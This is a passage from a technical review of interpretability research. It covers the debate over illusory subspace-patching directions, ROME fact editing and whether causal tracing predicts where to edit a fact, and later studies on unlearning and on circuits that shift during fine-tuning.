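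Wu and colleagues support this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the faithful direction and the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the illusory one. Patching along either changes the output from the old input to the new one. Wu and colleagues applied the row-space test to $h_3$, whose row-space part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When the input changes from 1 to 5, patching $h_3$ moves the output to 5, but they calculate that patching its row-space part moves it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the way. The test therefore rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful.

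This figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it. The rescaled patch gives the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse. After rescaling, the illusory direction has the same row-space part as the faithful one, so it passes the test too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. Either way, the test doesn't separate the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the row space can have up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

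Wu and colleagues add that whether a direction looks faithful depends on the choice of coordinates. After a rotation, the toy network computes $x - x + x$, and the supposedly illusory direction carries one of the positive copies of $x$. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that a comparable rotation in a transformer would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. They consider components meaningful units because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different work.

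In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS reached about 85% in their earlier work on another model. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half when a probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so patching one matters if it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if it rarely changes the answer. The low accuracy doesn't show that the patch has no effect, but it is a good reason not to claim that the MLP represents the order of the names, which Makelov and colleagues don't claim.

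The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction only has to return the other prompt's answer, which many directions could do. The experiment therefore shows that illusory directions exist, but not that DAS would find them if researchers trained it on many facts and tested it on new ones. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used new sentences for testing.

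Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they ran DAS on the indirect-object task. Accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. It was about 11% in the residual stream entering that layer and 48% in the output of its attention heads. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10, both S-Inhibition heads, reduced accuracy most. The two groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 small carries the position signal but disagree about how to interpret the direction in the MLP.

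### What evidence would decide?

Patching the whole MLP can't distinguish an unused component from two signals that cancel, because both would have almost no net effect. Makelov and colleagues consider cancelling signals less likely, mainly because random weights also produce a direction that changes the output when patched, and because they expect one in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, although most MLPs matter little for a given task. A more direct test would be to look for ordinary prompts that change one of the supposed signals without the other, which should exist if the model uses both.

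Another approach is to search for a direction corresponding to a variable that the model surely doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Pythia-1b that makes the gender of a subject determine whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". They found one that worked well on held-out sentences. Good results on new examples, which Wu and colleagues recommend as evidence, are therefore not enough to show that the model uses a variable.

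Their search was slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS because it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. Ordinary DAS had a weaker effect and did not align the two features consistently. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations alone can produce the same problem, but only under stricter conditions.

They also respond to the nullspace argument by saying that the direction separating men from women need not be in the nullspace, since the model may use it to choose between "he" and "she". They consider the result spurious because it joins two causally unrelated directions. To detect this, they set the activation to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations of singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the gender variable,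 the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested how common such effects are by comparing patches along learned directions with whole-state patches at the same place. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the output the opposite way, as with the two diagonals in the example.

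In six models of up to a billion parameters, patching the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 combinations, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the MLP, but these cases are all in the residual stream, so restricting the search to the residual stream is not enough to prevent it. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

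When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of patching the whole state, the directions' effects stayed close to that target. The excess therefore comes largely from the training objective. They recommend always reporting the whole state's effect alongside that of a learned direction.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides an activation into subspaces that share as little information as possible, rather than rewarding large effects. It argues that this rules out the illusory directions. In the two-dimensional example, this method would reject the diagonals because $h_1$ determines both projections, so they carry the same information.

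The size of a patching effect can't show whether a direction is faithful. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), yet this direction has the best independent support, since the S-Inhibition heads write to it and the Name Movers read from it.

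## Does knowing where a fact is carried tell you where to edit it?

Causal tracing suggests that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts at the last subject token, but it can't show that their weights store those facts. To test whether they do, Meng and colleagues edited the weights with their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The edits worked well, which the researchers took as confirmation of the tracing result. Later work found that tracing a fact is almost useless for choosing which layer to edit.

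### An MLP as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a *linear associative memory*, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. The vector $k$ that enters $W$ is a *key*, and the output $Wk$ is the *value* it retrieves. On this view, the key at "le" identifies the Space Needle, and the value contains some of its properties. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention heads.)

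If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and values, $W$ is the matrix that brings $WK$ as close as possible to $V$. To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, ROME adds a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ in three steps.

1. Choose the key. Run the model on texts that end with "Space Needle" and record the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token. Average over 50 texts with different random openings, because the words before the name affect this vector.
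2. Choose the value. Use gradient descent to find an MLP output at that token that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A second term in the objective penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as the same kind of thing. The weights stay fixed in this step.
3. Insert the pair. Change $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible.

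The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $C = KK^\top$ describes which directions the model's keys usually take, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as required. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the same change $v_* - Wk_*$:

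$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

In an invented example with two dimensions, $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first entry of a key is typically larger in magnitude than the second. The key (1, 0) then receives 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change, and (0, 1) receives 80%. Without $C$, each would receive 50%. The formula therefore makes smaller changes along directions that are common in other text and larger changes along rarer ones.

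### How well the edits work

The first test used 10,000 question-answering records from an existing dataset, zsRE. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 88.1% of rephrased ones. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% and 82.1%. An editing network trained on zsRE did better on rephrased questions, at 99.3%. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed between 23% and 25% for every method, but this test is too easy because an edit is most likely to change answers about similar subjects, which unrelated facts don't cover.

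Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly for this reason. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false answer that the edit should produce, to which the model initially gives a low probability, and similar subjects whose answers should not change. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

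| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing network (MEND) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method in the table that carries over to rephrased prompts and mostly spares similar subjects. In GPT-J it scored 99.9% on the edited prompt, 99.1% on rephrased prompts and 78.9% on similar subjects. The edit is less complete than these scores suggest. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's average lead over the old one was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 62.7 on rephrased ones. ROME also works in only one direction, so changing the model's answers to both "The Space Needle is in" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" takes two edits.

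In one example, Meng and colleagues edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Given the prompt "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who", the edited model generated a continuation in which he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

High scores on the edited prompt are weak evidence about storage, because ROME's second step searches for a vector that produces the new answer. Comparing edits at different locations is more informative. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18. This is close to the layers that tracing had picked out on average, so Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs there store the facts. Their later method, MEMIT, can insert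 many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers.

### Tracing and editing the same facts

The average layer where tracing peaks could match the average best layer for editing even if tracing didn't help with any particular fact. Suppose tracing peaks at layer 4 for half the facts and at layer 8 for the other half, while editing works best at layer 6 for all of them. The average peak is also at layer 6, but choosing the layer where tracing peaks for each fact would give the wrong layer every time.

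*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact prompts that the 28-layer GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact by restoring five MLPs at a time. For each layer, they recorded the largest share of the lost probability that a restoration at any token recovered. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but for many facts this share peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

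They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and calculated a *rewrite score*,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 1% to 90% gives 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well it could be edited there was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. If editing worked best where the model stores a fact, the correlation should be positive.

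Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor accounts for ($R^2$). The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Most of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer tested. At every other layer tested, ROME's average rewrite score was above 96%, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This ceiling can't be the whole reason for the null result, because on rephrased prompts the layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect still raised this only to 30.3%. With fine-tuning in place of ROME, adding the tracing effect raised the figure for the original prompt from 75.6% to 75.8%.

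Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing fails to predict edit success because most facts are spread so widely that any layer holds part of them. They looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, the choice of edit layer alone explained 92.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%. Localisation also added little for zsRE, for GPT-2 XL, when they measured tracing effects only at the last subject token, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero.

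### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Because ROME inserts a false answer while tracing restores the true one, Hase and colleagues wondered whether this difference was masking a connection between tracing results and editing success. They tried four other editing problems, each with four editing methods. The last column of the table gives the largest gain in $R^2$, in percentage points, from adding the tracing effect.

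| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | normal | make a false answer more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | normal | produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | normal | make the right answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | normal | make the right answer more likely | 1.1 |
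| Fact Forcing | noisy | make the right answer more likely | 3.2 |

The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since one would expect a fact's location to matter most for removing it.

Fact Forcing has the same input and goal as causal tracing. Even so, the gain from considering tracing results as well as the edited layer reached about 3 percentage points only with fine-tuning. It was 0.3 points with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. In the best case, fine-tuning five layers, tracing alone accounted for 10.0% of the variation, the edited layer alone for 63.4%, and both together for 66.6%. Hase and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the noisy subject, because the choice of answer and the direction of the change made little difference in the other problems.

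Tracing still differs from Fact Forcing in that it copies in an activation the model itself computed, so its effect depends on what that activation already contains. Fact Forcing uses fine-tuning, which can create any output that leads to the right answer. A layer that contributes nothing to the model's own recall of Seattle may therefore still be a good place to insert a vector that makes later layers predict "Seattle".

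### Overriding a fact

This also suggests why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little. Hase and colleagues propose that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in earlier or later layers. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together raise the logit for "Seattle" by 3, and an edit at layer 6 raises the logit for "Paris" by 10. The model will answer "Paris", although the layers that supply "Seattle" are unchanged.

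Hase and colleagues summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but the two papers disagree about how plausible it is. Both cite Zhao and colleagues' study of reordered layers, which Hase and colleagues take to show that arbitrary swaps do a model great damage rather than little. On that reading, the override hypothesis is surprising, because later layers should depend on receiving the right information at the right point.

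The more general explanation is that tracing finds where activations carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt, which may not be where changing the weights would best alter the answer. The experiments therefore don't refute the tracing results, but they do show that successful edits aren't good evidence for them.

Some of what tracing suggested has proved useful. It pointed to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, and to early-to-middle MLPs, which are generally good places to edit. Hase and colleagues caution that a fact-by-fact comparison would be better evidence for the token finding too. But tracing doesn't help a researcher choose which of the early-to-middle layers to edit for a particular fact. A researcher using GPT-J would do better to edit layer 6 every time than to choose a layer by tracing each fact.

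### Can a successful edit confirm a location?

Many studies find a candidate location, change it, and treat the expected change in behaviour as confirmation. Hase and colleagues point out that this alone does not show whether edits work better where localisation is stronger, whether that location has to be changed, or whether changing another location would work better.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case where the usual evidence looks very strong but is misleading. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

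Following an earlier study, researchers trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They added a vector to each of these heads, pointing from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. They repeated the random selection 16 times, and the difference was highly significant.

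The comparison was unfair to the random heads, however. The probes and the added vectors came from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe probably also received a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. If $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in a layer and $W$ is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, the edit adds

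$$(a \cdot o)\,Wb.$$

Training chooses $a$ and $b$, but $b$ must be zero for every head outside the selected set. Like ROME's edit, this is a rank-one change to the weights.

Trained edits restricted to the 16 selected heads did about as well as edits trained without any restriction on the heads, but the random sets were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the unrestricted result, although none of those five had an accurate probe. They conclude that a successful edit at a location is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

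The single-head edits are not entirely local, because only $b$ is restricted and the strength of the edit, $a \cdot o$, can depend on every head in the layer. This gave the random heads no advantage over the selected ones, so the comparison still holds. It is less certain that the result extends to individual facts. Inducing a general preference for true answers from many places in the model may be easier than changing where the model places the Space Needle without affecting other landmarks.

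ROME's evidence was stronger than a single successful edit because it included the same optimisation at other layers and tokens. That comparison shows where the method works best. It shows where the model stores the original fact only if old and new facts belong in the same place, and the fact-by-fact results are evidence against that assumption. Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant directions is another reason for caution, since an edit can work through a pathway the model did not use before.

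### Editing the lookup

If an edit overrides a fact without erasing it, the original answer might still be recoverable. This matters for *unlearning*, which aims to remove knowledge, such as dangerous information, from a model. If a model places the Space Needle in Paris on one prompt but still picks Seattle in a multiple-choice question, it hasn't unlearned the original location.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation can help with editing if it finds the *fact lookup*, the MLPs that enrich the subject's state. They contrast this with *output tracing*, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching and scores components by their effect on the final answer. They expect output tracing to favour the components that extract an answer and bring it to the end of the prompt. Changing those components can block one way of retrieving a fact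 but leave it retrievable in other ways.

They located the lookup in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B in two ways. For athletes and their sports, they trained probes on the state at each layer and chose the MLPs where probe accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they used path patching twice. They first searched for heads and MLPs with a direct effect on the logit difference, which they took to be the extraction mechanism. Then they searched for MLPs that affect the answer through that mechanism.

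To edit the models, they fine-tuned only the selected components. The training rewarded the new answers, correct answers about other facts, and good predictions on ordinary text. Each set of components, whether chosen by output tracing, for its role in the fact lookup, or at random, had the same number of parameters.

The edits at the lookup MLPs were more robust than the others and had fewer side effects. The original answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions and less likely to return when Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. If retraining brings back facts that weren't in the retraining data, the edit probably hid them rather than removing them. Editing at locations found by output tracing was often no better than updating the entire model, and sometimes worse, which is consistent with Hase and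 colleagues' doubts.

Probes on the edited models also suggested that the lookup edits had changed the internal information about the athletes' sports. This evidence is less independent than the multiple-choice and relearning results, because probes had helped to choose the layers.

Guo and colleagues tested a different claim from Hase and colleagues, so both could be right. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a fact predicts the best layer for editing it, and mostly judged success by the probability of the new answer. Guo and colleagues asked which stage of recall to change, and judged success by whether the old answer survived. Knowing that early MLPs do the lookup may help to choose a group of MLPs for editing many facts, even if no method can choose the best layer for a single fact. The method Guo and colleagues used for CounterFact also relies on patching, but it measures effects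 that run through the extraction mechanism, so it can identify MLPs that have little direct influence on the output.

### Components that must stay

A second difficulty in unlearning is that a component that supports unwanted knowledge may also support something worth keeping. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for one circuit using the data to forget and another using the data to retain. They describe each circuit with AND and OR gates, then use a logic solver to find a setting of the components that breaks the first circuit and preserves the second.

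Suppose the retained task needs component B. If the unwanted behaviour needs both A and B, removing A is enough and B can stay. If either A or B alone can produce the unwanted behaviour, both would have to be removed, but removing B would harm the retained task. The method first trains components like A just to forget the unwanted behaviour, then trains conflicting components like B to forget it while retaining the other task. *CLUE* reports better forgetting and better retention than earlier localisation methods on two datasets of hazardous knowledge and one of harmful requests. Its training procedure also differs from theirs, so the improvement may not come from the choice of components alone.

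### Circuits that move during training

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, an overlapping team (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later questioned whether a circuit found before fine-tuning can guide it at all. ROME changes the weights in one step, but fine-tuning changes them repeatedly, so the components that matter may change during training. The team tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while fine-tuning the models on one task and trying to preserve performance on another.

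They measured movement by adding up the changes in the patching effects of all connections:

$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}} \right|,$$

where $I_{ij}$ is the effect of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. Circuits changed considerably during training, even for tasks the model could already do well. Connections that involve attention changed more than those that involve MLPs.

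This distance doesn't distinguish movement from a change in strength. If two connections with effects of 0.4 and 0.2 both double in strength, the changes sum to 0.6 even though the circuit has the same shape. But Chen and colleagues report that training replaced many of the important components in one task, about gender, so at least some of the change is movement.

One experiment tested whether the initial circuit is a useful guide by training only the 800 components it identified and freezing the rest. A control trained 800 random components with the same proportion of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the circuit did not do substantially better than the random components, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer parameters. Components chosen from a larger circuit did beat a random choice of the same size.

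Training components chosen from the circuit that exists after ordinary fine-tuning gave much better results on both tasks. This isn't yet a practical method, because researchers have to train the model once to find which parts to train. But it suggests that locating components can help if it is done in the fine-tuned model instead of the original one.

Chen and colleagues also compared unlearning biological knowledge with unlearning induction, the ability to continue repeated text. The table shows the error rate on the material the model should forget and the accuracy on the task it should retain. Higher is better for both.

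| Material to forget | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biological knowledge | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biological knowledge | Initial circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Initial circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

For biology, the circuit beats the random choice by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 points for induction. They attribute this to the smaller movement of MLP connections, on which factual knowledge mainly depends. They call the success of earlier localisation methods an "illusion of effectiveness" because researchers have mostly tested those methods on factual knowledge.

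"Illusion" seems too strong. If the MLPs that matter for facts stay in place, the initial circuit is informative about them, though the same method may fail for skills that depend on attention. The measured advantage is small in both cases, and for biology, training the circuit retained slightly less than training the whole model.

### Editing first and locating afterwards

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song reverse the usual order by editing a fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, then looking for what changed inside the model. They use a *cross-layer transcoder* to approximate the MLPs with a large set of features that are often easier to interpret than neurons. From these features they build an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active ones influence each other and the answer. Features that appear or disappear after the edit are candidates for the new and old knowledge, respectively.

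Over 500 edits, an average of 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as new, and 27.2% of those in the original graph counted as lost. Small side effects cause many of these changes, so Friedman and Song measured how much features change on prompts about similar subjects, where the edit should not change the answer. Counting only changes larger than these reduced the shares to 14.0% and 3.2%.

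When an edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the new features included some for Caesar and the Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. The lost features included some for the Louvre, the French Revolution and French ports. The method therefore finds knowledge related to the two cities as well as their names.

Where the features changed is a poor guide to where the model kept the original fact. Many of the new features were at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, inside the band where MEMIT had written the change, so their location partly reflects the editing method. A few features with no clear meaning appeared in as many as 12 of 25 edits and probably reflect the editing itself. The lost features were mostly at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25, where the model reads out its answer. We would expect this if the edit overrides the old association at the subject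 without removing it. But the transcoder was trained on the unedited model and fits the edited one less well, so it may miss some changes.

Friedman and Song tested the features by patching them in the unedited model, usually on 24 edits. Activating the top 5% of new features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the vocabulary average, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen for their influence on the answer. The two sets were about equally good at suppressing the old answer, with falls of 42.4 and 41.3 logits. After small movements were filtered out, the features chosen for influence did better, with a fall of 35.3 logits against 24.8. Falls this large may depend on unnatural settings, since the search allowed values up to eight times a feature's normal activation with the sign reversed. On this evidence, editing a fact first helps to find features that can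 produce the new answer, but adds little to what the unedited model's graph shows about the old one.
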